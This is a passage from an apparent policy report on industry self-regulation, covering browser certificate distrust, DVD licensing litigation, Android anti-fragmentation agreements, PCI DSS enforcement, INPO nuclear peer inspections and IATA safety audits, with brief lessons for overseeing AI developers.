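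The Entrust measure spared websites this trouble by leaving existing certificates alone. Shorter certificate lifetimes had made this easier since 2017. When Google made its first Symantec proposal, a new certificate could be valid for 39 months, so waiting for the last one to expire would have taken over three years. The 398-day limit that Apple forced through in 2020 cut the wait to about 13 months. Chrome could also now apply a cut-off by reading the timestamp from the public log. An issuer can backdate the start date it writes on a certificate, but not the log's signed timestamp. It also mattered that Google doubted the checks behind Symantec's old certificates, whereas its complaint about Entrust concerned how the company would behave in future.

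### Software that copied the list without the date

Many programs other than browsers need to verify certificates, including mail servers and tools that fetch data from other computers. Much of this software, especially on Linux, uses a copy of Mozilla's list. Before the Entrust cut-off, Ayer's *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* surveyed prominent programs and packages that use the list and found that the vast majority would handle the cut-off wrongly.

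Mozilla's list can attach a cut-off date to an issuer's root, and Firefox reads it. Most other programs take their roots from a simpler file generated from Mozilla's list. That file has no standard place for the date, so whoever generates it must either keep Entrust or remove it. Keeping it makes the software accept new Entrust certificates that Firefox would reject, while removing it makes the software also reject older certificates that Mozilla meant to keep trusting. Ayer found more cases of the first error than the second. He advised anyone whose server dealt with such programs to replace their Entrust certificates before 30 November.

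Ayer also thought that Mozilla should have restricted certificates by expiry date rather than issue date. Firefox did not yet require certificates to appear in the public logs, so Entrust could in theory have evaded the cut-off by backdating certificates, with little risk of detection. If Firefox had instead refused Entrust certificates that expired after 2 January 2026, 398 days after the cut-off, backdating would not have helped. Ayer saw the cut-off less as a security measure than as a way to retire an issuer that had fallen below the required standard but posed no immediate danger.

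### Who holds the browser makers to account

A website owner commenting on Google's Symantec proposal accused Google of hurting more than 30,000 innocent bystanders to punish their supplier. His own site had lost its certificates when Google acted against StartCom, a cheaper issuer, for misleading the public about its ownership. Other commenters replied that browsers can't rely on any certificate from an issuer they no longer trust, and that customers should blame the issuer. That is a fair answer on security, but it doesn't help an owner who couldn't judge the issuer's internal procedures when he chose it.

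No outside body approved Google's decision, and an issuer can appeal such a decision only to the browser maker that made it. Google had opened the discussion through its public process for changing Chrome's web features, but it skipped the usual approval step for the final plan, calling the matter a "product-level decision".

Browser makers do consider issuers' responses, however. Mozilla published Symantec's answers beside each accusation, asked the company to confirm the facts and struck out some accusations for lack of evidence. Google also changed its original plan considerably. It postponed the first deadline for old certificates from August 2017 to April 2018 and left the loss of EV status, which one participant had called "punitive rather than fact-based", out of its final timetable. An issuer can also apply again with new roots.

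Several browser makers judge each case, which ought to protect an issuer from one company's error or malice, but their decisions are not fully independent. Mozilla had wanted to reject Symantec's oldest certificates in December 2017. When Google chose April 2018, Mozilla's Markham pointed out that Firefox would bear the compatibility risk alone if it moved first, and he made Google's date the default. When only one browser shows a warning, users tend to blame the browser. Browser makers therefore have a reason to follow Chrome, the largest browser.

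Google also had its own interests in the Symantec case. It had recently set up an issuer, and both Google and Apple ran smaller issuers under Symantec's roots. The distrust plan exempted the smaller ones because they were independently operated and audited. There is little evidence in the record that Google wanted Symantec's customers. Google's first alternative would have left those customers with Symantec, and Mozilla, which sold no certificates, reached much the same conclusion from a public list of evidence.

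### Whether large issuers get gentler treatment

Browser makers immediately and permanently removed the Dutch issuer DigiNotar after it played down a security failure in 2011. Symantec, by contrast, had more than three years between the discovery of the google.com certificate and the final deadline, and its owners received $950 million when they exited. TechTarget's *Symantec certificate authority offers counter-proposal to Google* reports that some in the browser community feared Symantec would escape serious consequences.

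Symantec clearly got more time because of its size, and Google openly cited Symantec's market share as a reason for delay. It is less clear that size earned Symantec leniency in any other way. Hackers had broken into DigiNotar and produced false certificates that attackers used against real people, while investigators had found nothing comparable at Symantec. Entrust, a much smaller issuer, got better terms for its existing customers than Symantec did. The delay also mainly helped the websites, although Symantec benefited too because it had something to sell as long as its certificates still worked.

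An issuer that can sell its customer list when it leaves the market loses less than the full value of its business (V in the compliance condition), so the threat of distrust is a somewhat weaker deterrent. A buyer will presumably pay less for a business that must be sold by a deadline, but nobody has published an estimate of the discount.

### Conditions for enforcement by a gatekeeper

Browser makers could act against Symantec and Entrust because of four features of the certificate market:

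- public evidence of violations
- a small number of gatekeepers
- suppliers that customers can replace
- gatekeepers that don't sell the regulated product as their main business

Public certificate logs made violations easier to detect and punishment easier to defend. Google could use them to show, without Symantec's cooperation, that the company's first count of improperly issued certificates was wrong. But a log contains only the finished certificate, which can look normal even if nobody checked the applicant. Audits should have covered that gap, yet they failed for seven years to stop CrossCert's violations, which went back to 2010. When auditors did report problems, the reports helped only if someone acted on them.

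Certificate issuers could not go elsewhere because there were so few browser makers. If the web had fifty small browsers, one that rejected a popular issuer would mostly drive its own users to the others. Chrome is so widely used that websites need certificates that it accepts. The same concentration makes Google's errors harmful to everyone else, which is why there are objections about accountability.

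Browser makers could enforce their rules more easily because certificate issuers were replaceable. Any trusted issuer can supply an equivalent certificate, and site owners have been able to get one free since Let's Encrypt opened. Symantec was the hardest to replace because of its scale and its old root certificates, and browser makers took longest to remove it. Removing a supplier with no substitute would deprive the gatekeeper's own users of the product, so the gatekeeper would probably back down.

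Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla make their money from advertising, devices, software and search deals, so they lose little when an issuer leaves the market. The Wi-Fi Alliance's members, by contrast, sold the products it certified. A cloud company that sold its own AI models and refused to host a rival's would have a far greater conflict of interest than Google has.

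## Licences and contracts that control what members may ship

Some organisations own something that a company must build into its product or connect to, such as a decryption key, patent, trademark, software or payment network. They license it only to companies that agree by contract to limits on what they sell. If a company breaks the contract, the owner can withdraw the licence, claim money, or ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to stop.

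A licence is harder to leave than a voluntary body. A trade association's member can often resign and owe nothing, but a licensee that leaves has to give up the key or the software and may still owe damages. In the compliance condition, V becomes the value of everything the company makes with the licensed item, and S becomes whatever the contract lets the owner collect. Somebody still has to decide whether the company broke the contract, and a company with a lot at stake will argue. One such dispute, over a DVD server, lasted ten years, while another, over an Android phone, ended before the phone went on sale.

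### Kaleidescape and the DVD keys

Film studios scramble the video on DVDs to make copying harder. A player needs secret keys to unscramble it, and the disc won't play until the drive completes a step that the law firm Loeb & Loeb likens to a secret handshake in *RealNetworks, Inc., et al. v. DVD Copy Control Association* (2009). The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), a non-profit made up of film studios, electronics makers and computer companies, licenses this Content Scramble System (CSS). Every licensee agrees to the same rules.

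Kaleidescape, a Californian company, took a licence from the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) and built a home server that copied films from their discs. The Los Angeles Times reported in *State appeals court rules against Kaleidescape in DVD case* (2009) that the server kept a permanent copy, so its owner could watch the film without the disc. Kaleidescape met the association in January 2004 but couldn't convince it that the licence allowed this. According to Residential Systems' *What Kaleidescape's DVD CCA Lawsuit Settlement Means to Dealers*, the association sued on 7 December 2004.

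Much of the case depended on which documents Kaleidescape had agreed to. DVD CCA published its procedural rules but treated parts of its technical specifications as trade secrets. Companies received the technical specifications only after signing the licence and paying a fee, according to CDRinfo's *DVDCCA Files Opening Brief in Appeal of Kaleidescape Decision*. Kaleidescape received one document, the "CSS General Specifications", after signing, and the standard licence did not refer to it specifically. In 2007 a trial judge ruled that the document was not part of the contract and that Kaleidescape had complied with its licence. He also found that DVD CCA had not shown irreparable harm, Courthouse News Service reported. Courts usually require proof of this before granting an injunction.

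A California appeal court reversed the ruling in August 2009. The judges reasoned that Kaleidescape had signed the licence knowing it would have to build its system to the association's specifications. The General Specifications therefore bound the company even though the licence did not name them, according to Loeb & Loeb's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Kaleidescape, Inc* (2009). The judges left the trial court to decide what the specifications required and whether Kaleidescape had broken them.

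That took until March 2012, when a second trial judge found a breach and issued a permanent injunction. Kaleidescape appealed the next day, and the appeal court suspended the injunction while the case continued. In June 2014 the two sides settled. Kaleidescape dropped its appeal and accepted the injunction, effective 30 November 2014, according to its announcement (Kaleidescape, 2014). The parties did not disclose the remaining terms, according to CDRinfo's *DVD CCA Ends Litigation with Kaleidescape*.

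DVD CCA got its injunction against Kaleidescape a week short of ten years after it sued, and none had been in force in the meantime. By then Kaleidescape was promoting electronic distribution of films, so the banned product may already have been past its peak.

Nearly half of the ten-year Kaleidescape dispute was spent on whether one document was part of the licence. The association could have stated its rule as plainly as a clause quoted by Audioholics, which requires the disc to be physically present in the player or drive and forbids the product from making a lasting copy of the unscrambled film. If Kaleidescape had signed a licence containing that clause, it would have had very little to argue about. Clearer wording would not have removed all the delay, though, because more than two years passed between the injunction and the settlement, after the trial court had already decided what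 the terms meant.

The case also shows that the compliance condition is incomplete. Kaleidescape openly sold a machine whose main feature was the disputed copying, so detection was not a problem. But the company could reasonably discount a penalty that was years away and that it might escape. When only a court can enforce a rule, p has to be the chance of being caught and then losing, and the penalty has to be discounted for delay.

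DVD CCA did better against RealNetworks, which in 2008 tried to sell RealDVD, a program for copying DVDs to a computer. About 2,700 people bought it before a federal judge barred its sale with a preliminary injunction in August 2009. RealNetworks later paid the studios $4.5 million and accepted a permanent ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *RealDVD copying software dies in $4.5-million settlement* (2010). The studios had also sued, under a federal statute against circumventing copy protection, so the case did not depend only on the wording of a licence.

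In *California Court Rules Against Consumers and Innovation in DVD Copy Control Trial*, Kaleidescape suggested that DVD CCA persisted because the large electronics and computer firms on its board were afraid of a better product. Kaleidescape offered no evidence of their motives, and the studios had an obvious reason to oppose copying, since a server owner could copy a borrowed or rented disc. But a board that includes a licensee's competitors will raise this suspicion.

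### Android's anti-fragmentation agreements

Google publishes the source code of Android, its phone operating system, and anyone may modify it to make their own version, called a fork. But the open-source licence does not cover Google's own apps, the most important of which is the Play Store, where users download other apps. A manufacturer that wants Google's apps has to sign separate contracts.

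From at least January 2011, manufacturers could get the Play Store and Google Search only if they accepted an Anti-Fragmentation Agreement. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026), the agreement required every device a manufacturer sold with Android or an Android fork to meet Google's compatibility standard and pass a series of tests, even if it carried none of Google's apps. A company that wanted the Play Store on its main phones therefore could not sell any model with an incompatible fork.

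Google had a reasonable technical argument for compatibility. In *The Benefits & Importance of Compatibility* (2012), Andy Rubin, who ran Android, imagined a manufacturer whose phones read a command to sleep for some number of milliseconds as the same number of seconds. Google Maps would run terribly on those phones, although its programmers had done nothing wrong. If this kept happening, customers would leave Android, and app developers would follow. Google provided a free test suite to catch such errors. Rubin counted 500 million compatible devices and more than 85 members of the Open Handset Alliance, the consortium that Google had formed around Android.

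Rubin published this defence on 14 September 2012, the day after Acer cancelled the Shanghai launch of a phone running Aliyun, an operating system made by the Chinese company Alibaba. According to *Acer-Aliyun Phone Launch Delayed After Google Pressure*, published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, Google threatened to cancel Acer's licence to use Android on its other phones. About 90 percent of Acer's phones ran Android. Acer said only that Google had "expressed concerns" (The Next Web, 2012), but Google soon confirmed its objection publicly, calling Aliyun a non-compatible version of Android and pointing out that alliance members had promised not to ship devices running such versions.

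Alibaba replied that Aliyun was a separate system, not a version of Android, although both were built on Linux and Aliyun could run some Android apps. Its spokesman wanted Google to define "Android". The question was fair, but Acer had no reason to wait for the answer. Its gain from breaking the agreement, G, was the profit on one new model in China, while V covered nine-tenths of its phones. The breach was also certain to be detected, because the phone was launched at a press conference.

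The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) later documented several similar cases. K-Touch, a Chinese manufacturer, lost access to the Play Store after it released an Aliyun phone in 2011 (KFTC, 2021). LG had prepared to make Amazon's first Kindle Fire tablet, which ran an Android fork called Fire OS, but the project fell through when the companies realised that it would violate LG's agreement with Google. LG risked losing early access to new Android code, which Google gave to signatories about six months before publication. HTC, Sony, Samsung, LG and ZTE later declined to make Fire OS phones.

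The agreements also affected devices other than phones. Samsung released its first smartwatch in 2013 with its own fork and 70 apps from other companies. After Google objected, Samsung moved to a different system, Tizen, which then had no apps from outside developers. It replaced Tizen with Google's watch software in 2021. The KFTC believes that competition in smartwatches would otherwise have been very different, which is plausible but impossible to check.

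Amazon released the Kindle Fire without LG because it did not need the Play Store and so had nothing to lose by breaking Google's rule. The agreements worked on established phone makers because they needed the store, and they came to need it more as Google added programming interfaces that it licensed with its apps instead of publishing them with Android. Apps written to use those interfaces did not work properly on a fork of Android without expensive repairs.

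### The European case

On 18 July 2018 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google about €4.34 billion for abusing its dominant position. It condemned four practices, including the anti-fragmentation agreements. The others involved requiring manufacturers to install Google Search and the Chrome browser, and paying some companies not to install a rival search service.

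The Commission accepted that Google could use the agreements to demand compatibility from devices with Google's apps on them. But it considered it abusive to extend that demand to a manufacturer's other devices, because this kept forks off the market altogether.

Google appealed to the EU's General Court, which ruled on 14 September 2022. The judges relied partly on Google's internal documents, which showed that one purpose of the agreements was to deprive incompatible forks of customers. They also relied on evidence that six of the largest manufacturers had refused to make Fire OS devices and told Amazon that doing so would clearly breach their agreements. Google answered that Fire OS had failed for other reasons, such as the missing Play Store. The court accepted that other causes were possible, but said they were not independent of Google's policies either.

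The court rejected Google's justifications. Google argued that fragmentation threatened Android's survival, but the court thought this could not justify shutting forks out completely, given Android's market power. Google also argued that bad forks would damage its reputation, but it had not shown that a less drastic measure, forbidding their makers to use the names "Google" and "Android", would be inadequate. When Google complained that others were profiting from its work, the court answered that Google had chosen to publish the code.

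The General Court annulled the part of the decision on payments tied to exclusive search and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 2 July 2026. Google cannot appeal further. According to the court's press release, *Google Android* (2026), the agreements were liable to limit the market for incompatible versions of Android and so strengthen Google's dominance. Financial Express' *Europe’s top court upholds Google’s €4.1 billion antitrust fine* reports that Google told reporters it had already changed its agreements to comply with the 2018 decision.

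The KFTC fined Google 207.4 billion won in 2021 and barred it from requiring the agreement for access to the Play Store or early code. The Seoul High Court upheld that decision in January 2024, according to *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The agreements survive in revised form, which Cleary Gottlieb's *General Court Partially Annuls European Commission Decision in Google Android* calls Android Compatibility Commitments.

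### Card payments and PCI DSS

When a customer pays by card, the shop sends the card details to its own bank, the acquiring bank, which passes them over a network such as Visa's to the bank that issued the card. A thief who steals the details from the shop can make counterfeit cards, and much of the loss falls on the issuing banks. Shops would probably spend too little on preventing such thefts if nobody charged them for the damage.

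The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets 12 main requirements for companies that store, process or handle card data. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, plays no part in enforcing it, according to its technology chief in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*. The card networks enforce it through a chain of contracts. Visa's operating rules bind the acquiring bank, whose contract requires the merchant to follow both Visa's rules and PCI DSS. If Visa charges the bank over a data theft, the merchant must repay the bank.

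Hackers broke into the network of Genesco, a retailer with 2,440 stores. From December 2009 to December 2010, their software copied unencrypted card data on its way to Genesco's two acquiring banks, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third. Visa claimed that the thieves had compromised every card Genesco processed over a one-year period, according to BakerHostetler's *Visa Loses Motion to Dismiss in Genesco Case*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Genesco Wins One, Loses One in Its Case Challenging* (2013) puts Visa's total charge at $13,298,900.

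Ordinary fines were only a tiny part of this, at $5,000 for each bank, as the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2013) reported in *Genesco takes VISA to court over data breach*. The rest was assessments for operating expenses and counterfeit fraud. The banks paid Visa, took the money from Genesco's accounts and gave Genesco their right to recover it from Visa. A bank in this position has little reason to contest a charge, because it can pass on the cost and depends on the network it would be fighting.

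The retailer Genesco sued Visa in March 2013, arguing that it had complied with PCI DSS throughout and that Visa had broken its own rules. Under those rules, a bank was liable only if a violation had allowed the theft and at least 10,000 accounts were compromised. Genesco said neither condition had been met, according to The Fraud Practice's *Retailer Sues Visa in Attempts to Recover Fines for Data Breach*. It also claimed that California law barred Visa from collecting fines for breaches of contract, according to Law360's *Genesco Inc. v. Visa, Inc. et al*. In July the judge refused to dismiss Genesco's unfair-competition claims. He later denied Genesco an early judgment, which left most of the important questions open at the end of 2013.

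The argument about fines matters to any consortium that wants to set S by contract. Courts generally let a party to a contract recover its losses but are reluctant to let it punish the other side, so a large charge is safer if the party imposing it can present it as compensation. But a sanction that passes through several contracts can fail at any of them, and presenting it as compensation can make it harder to pass on. In one case described in Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor*, a court found that card-network assessments compensated for an injury and so did not count as "fees, fines or penalties", for which the merchant had accepted a higher limit on its liability. In another, a US appeal court held that the retailer Spec's did not owe its payment processor, First Data, for the networks' assessments. First Data had withheld money from Spec's card sales to cover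 them, and the court treated this as the serious breach of contract, not the retailer's failure to comply with PCI DSS.

### How many merchants comply

Verizon, a telecoms company that also assesses firms for PCI DSS, has published compliance rates for years. They come from interim assessments, which test whether an organisation still has every required control in place between its annual validations. In Verizon's 2013 report, 7.5 percent of organisations passed. Digital Transactions reported that the pass rate rose to 11.1 percent in the 2014 report and 20 percent the year after. According to Verizon, full compliance reached 48.4 percent in 2015 and 55.4 percent in 2016, then fell for three years in a row. It was 27.9 percent in the 2020 edition, which Verizon summarised in *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*.

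Verizon's compliance rates cover only the organisations it assessed, and a company that missed even one control counted as failing. Verizon also sells help with compliance. But the rates are low for a standard that merchants have promised in writing to follow, and if Verizon's clients are better run than most merchants, the rate for all merchants would be even lower.

Verizon also reported in 2017 that none of the breached organisations it had investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This suggests that the standard helps, though investigators who look for missing controls after a theft are likely to find one.

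The compliance condition explains part of the poor record. A merchant usually pays a large assessment only after a theft, so p is roughly the yearly chance of a serious breach that is traced to it. If that chance were, hypothetically, 1 percent, an assessment the size of Genesco's would have an expected cost of $133,000 a year. Spread over 2,440 stores, that is about $55 a store, which buys very little security. Lawsuits and lost customers add to the cost of a breach, but a merchant would face those even without PCI DSS. The networks could raise V enormously by threatening to stop taking a merchant's payments, but they have little reason to do this to a large retailer, because they and the banks earn fees on its sales.

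### Who has to go to court

Google stopped Acer's phone before its launch. Visa's main charges reached Genesco about two years after the theft ended, and DVD CCA needed a decade to stop Kaleidescape. The speed differed largely because of who had to sue. Google could have withheld its apps from Acer, which would then have had to sue while it had no Play Store to offer its customers. Genesco's banks held its money and could deduct the charges, so Genesco had to sue to recover them. DVD CCA had already handed over its keys, so it had to persuade a judge while Kaleidescape kept selling.

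A licensor that can withhold something gets its way during a dispute, even if a court later rules against it. Google's agreements were in force for more than seven years before the Commission ruled against them, and the company's two appeals took almost eight more. It is now impossible to know how many Aliyun or Fire OS phones would have been sold in that time without the agreements.

This advantage also changes the effect of an unclear rule. DVD CCA suffered from its vague paperwork because it had to prove its case. Google's test suite was precise, but no test could settle whether Aliyun was a version of Android, and that uncertainty helped Google. Acer gave in without a ruling, as did the manufacturers that turned Amazon down. PCI DSS is detailed, yet Genesco and Visa disagreed about whether Genesco had met it, and Genesco was out of pocket while they argued.

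The licensors also protected different people. The DVD rule served studios that wanted to sell discs, at the expense of buyers who wanted a more convenient way to watch the ones they owned. Google's compatibility rule helped app developers and phone users, but the European courts found that Google had extended it to other devices to keep competitors out. PCI DSS has the strongest claim to protect outsiders, since cardholders and issuing banks suffer when a shop loses card data. It also has the lowest documented compliance of the three. The card networks lose business if they exclude a merchant that ignores it, whereas Google lost almost nothing by threatening Acer.

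## Peer inspection backed by insurers and fellow members

Visa usually learns that a shop has neglected card security after thieves have stolen the data. The companies that run US nuclear plants wanted to find careless operators sooner. After a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which they inspect one another's plants.

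In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), Rees reports that officials told him each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the Three Mile Island accident. Fear of the worst operators brought the utilities together. They gave INPO a board made up mainly of their own chief executives, so INPO's president reports to people whose plants he grades.

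### How INPO inspects a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in detail as a possible model for oil companies in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, another third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest join for that one inspection and can't come from the company being inspected. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site and then takes a week or two to write its report and review it with INPO's president. Inspectors watch the operators handle exercises in a simulator and, where possible, a real startup or shutdown. They also examine maintenance, training and how the staff deal with their own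 mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it thinks they would encourage managers to tick boxes.

The plant must respond with a plan for each problem. INPO monitors weak plants more closely and arranges help from other plants. It posts useful lessons on a private website for the whole industry, without naming the plant.

INPO also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive describes collecting data such as a plant's power history over the month and number of events. Companies can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry. If INPO sees a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement".

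Borrowing inspectors from member plants gives INPO people who know how a good plant runs, and they take ideas back to their own plants. INPO also pays its permanent staff industry salaries, which a government agency generally can't pay. The risk is that an inspector will go easy on colleagues who may inspect his own plant next year.

### Grades, chief executives and the insurer

INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2010, roughly 40 percent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. Each year, usually in November, INPO's president reads out every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former nuclear chief compared to an Academy Award.

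Executives in other industries also press lagging companies to improve, as under the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, but INPO's members have a recent grade for every plant. They can respond to a bad grade, for instance by lending the company experienced staff.

Plants with top INPO grades pay lower insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the operators own, covers damage and decontamination at their plants, and its staff may view the grades at INPO's office. *Changing Business as Usual* calls the lower premiums a "tremendous financial incentive" but doesn't say how much a better grade saves.

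The insurer also makes it hard to leave INPO. A utility that resigned would have to show NEIL how it would replace INPO's oversight, and NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the utility's cover. No utility had tried to resign when the commission reported. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety agency, requires plant owners to carry property insurance, so a utility that lost its cover could have trouble keeping its licence. V in the compliance condition is therefore close to the value of the plant.

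The NRC also inspects plants itself and can order them to close. INPO meets the agency four times a year to discuss trends, and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO's most famous intervention was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors operated by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out its history in a letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

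INPO found clear signs of decline in December 1984. The next month it told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that supervisors were unwilling to correct their staff. Plant managers believed their superiors might overturn any strong action they took to enforce standards.

The inspectors returned in December 1985, earlier than normal, and recorded 431 deficiencies, 141 of which involved staff performance. Some operators read unauthorised material, skipped routine equipment checks or handed over their shift in the locker room. INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating. Only three of the other 44 plants it had evaluated since its previous visit were rated that low.

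Philadelphia Electric's managers came to the closing meeting ready to dispute the findings, and they won the argument on four or five of them. Pate complained to Everett that the company was using its expertise "to defend the status quo". Even if INPO dropped a fifth of the 431 items, he wrote, Peach Bottom would still have significantly more than most plants. Everett answered that Pate had misread the company's response. He said his managers had challenged some items to help INPO improve its inspections, and that he would not rest until Peach Bottom was among INPO's highest-rated plants.

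According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a grade of 5 from INPO triggers a shutdown. Peach Bottom's 5 did not trigger one in 1986, and the plant ran for more than another year. INPO sent a small team in April to check progress, and Pate met Everett and Austin to discuss an error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. In October INPO inspected the plant again, saw some improvement and raised its grade to 4.

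The government was giving similar warnings. The NRC had fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 for violations caused by staff errors. In June 1985, one of its inspectors saw a reactor operator apparently asleep on duty, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The agency criticised the plant's management again in June 1986, and its chairman met Everett privately that November.

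### The shutdown and the change of leadership

In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers saw serious misconduct and told the company's managers. When this did not help, they went to the NRC.

The NRC ordered the shutdown on 31 March 1987. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) told the agency's commissioners that investigators had confirmed reports of operators sleeping, playing video games and leaving the control room unattended before the order was issued. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but Pate himself attributed it to the reports of sleeping operators. In his chronology of INPO's dealings with the plant, no entry from before the shutdown mentions sleeping, although INPO had criticised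 the operators' discipline for two years. Engineers who stayed through the shifts had learned more about the operators' conduct than teams that visited for two weeks, which is one reason to embed evaluators at AI developers.

At Everett's request, INPO formed a panel of five industry people to advise on recovery. The company then sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with the panel. In August Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well win approval to restart, but its improvements would probably not last because head office had not changed. His chronology mentions no earlier contact with the directors. INPO had previously delivered its warnings to Everett and Austin, the executives who most needed replacing.

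Austin met Pate on 10 September to rebut this, saying that consultants had found the problems to be unique to Peach Bottom. The next day the consulting firm's president telephoned Pate to say that the problems originated in head office, and that he had made this clear to the company weeks before. On 14 September Philadelphia Electric still blamed the plant in a meeting with the NRC's commissioners. An NRC spokesman called the chairman's reply the "strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

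INPO put Peach Bottom back in the lowest category that month. At a meeting on 29 October, Everett asked, in Pate's paraphrase, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company. In December Austin refused to let INPO read the company's internal investigation and gave way only after a long call from Pate. INPO found a seven-inch stack of interview records but no written analysis. One witness described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

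In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Shift supervisors and the plant manager had lost their jobs, he wrote, but apparently nobody at head office had answered for the failure. He wanted the board to hold people there accountable and to bring in enough outsiders to change the company's culture. He also asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the NRC's senior officials, all of whom could make the company's position much worse.

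Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January and said it raised "no new substantive issues". Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, dates his resignation to 3 February. On 7 March the company announced that a new president, Joseph Paquette, would also take over from Everett in April, and that Corbin McNeill would run its nuclear business. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) gives the same dates. Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) said Everett would stay on the board as chairman of its executive committee.

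By March 1989, according to an NRC memo filed with Stello's paper, the company had replaced managers from the shifts up to the chief executive, about half of them with outsiders. The NRC approved a restart the following month. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, mostly for plant modifications and replacement power.

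INPO probably influenced who left and when, because the resignations came so soon after Pate's letter. But by then the plant had been idle for nine months and the NRC had rejected the company's explanation. INPO had tried and failed for over two years to change the same executives' behaviour while the reactors were running.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

The US nuclear industry has clearly improved since 1979. Its reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output around 1980 and have produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s. *Changing Business as Usual* also reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in "collective radiation accident rates" since the 1980s. The last phrase is probably a mistake for workers' collective radiation exposure, which INPO tracks. The commission concluded that INPO "does appear to have helped".

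It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to INPO, because every operator belongs to it and there are no non-members to compare. Other changes could also account for some of the improvement. The NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning after Three Mile Island, and from the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running.

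INPO's effect can't be separated from the NRC's at Peach Bottom either. INPO gave the plant its lowest grade five months before the NRC's critical assessment of June 1986, but the NRC had already imposed three fines before the first INPO warning in Pate's chronology. Both bodies had identified weak management before the shutdown, but neither had got it replaced.

Rees presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation, but recognises that its authority owes much to the NRC's power to punish. Both bodies have missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years of INPO evaluations and NRC inspections.

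### What secrecy costs

INPO shows a plant's assessment to its managers and the grade to the other chief executives, but makes neither public. The usual defence is that staff will speak more openly if they don't expect to see their words in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is plausible, and INPO's inspectors depend heavily on what staff tell them.

But neighbours, investors and the officials who set electricity prices can't find out that a plant has a grade of 4. Peach Bottom's neighbours couldn't see its grade of 5 in January 1986, when it would have been most useful to them. Pate's letter is available because it went to the NRC, whose copy is marked as part of a freedom of information request.

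Because INPO's grades are secret, researchers also cannot check whether low-rated plants later had more accidents, or whether INPO spotted trouble before the NRC did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both bodies of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO could answer part of that criticism by publishing old grades.

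### Airline safety audits

Airlines have a similar system, in which anyone can look up who has passed. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade association that includes most large international airlines, launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. It later made IOSA registration a condition of membership, though non-members can also apply.

Auditors from organisations that IATA approves examine an airline's flying, maintenance, cabin safety, cargo handling and management. The airline must fix the problems they find to get onto the IOSA register, and must pass again, normally every two years, to stay on it. IATA publishes the names on the register but not the audit reports. An airline that drops off the register can lose sales through partner airlines as well as its IATA membership, because other carriers often look for IOSA registration before they sell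 seats on a partner's flights.

IATA reports that audited airlines had about 0.9 accidents per million flights in 2019, compared with about 1.6 for airlines not on the register. Over the previous five years the rates were about 1.0 and 2.7. Accidents are so rare that a few more or fewer can change the gap considerably from one year to the next.

Selection probably explains part of this gap. An airline with modern aircraft, good records and a strict national regulator can pass the audit cheaply, so it has more reason to apply. Many airlines outside the register are small, and some fly older aircraft into poorly equipped airports. They would probably have more accidents even if the audit had no effect. Making the audit a condition of membership doesn't remove this selection effect, because weak airlines can stay out of IATA. A better test would follow the same airlines before and after their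 first audit and compare them with unaudited airlines that had similar fleets, routes and regulators. Even then, an airline might have improved its management at the same time as it applied for the audit.

### The American Petroleum Institute

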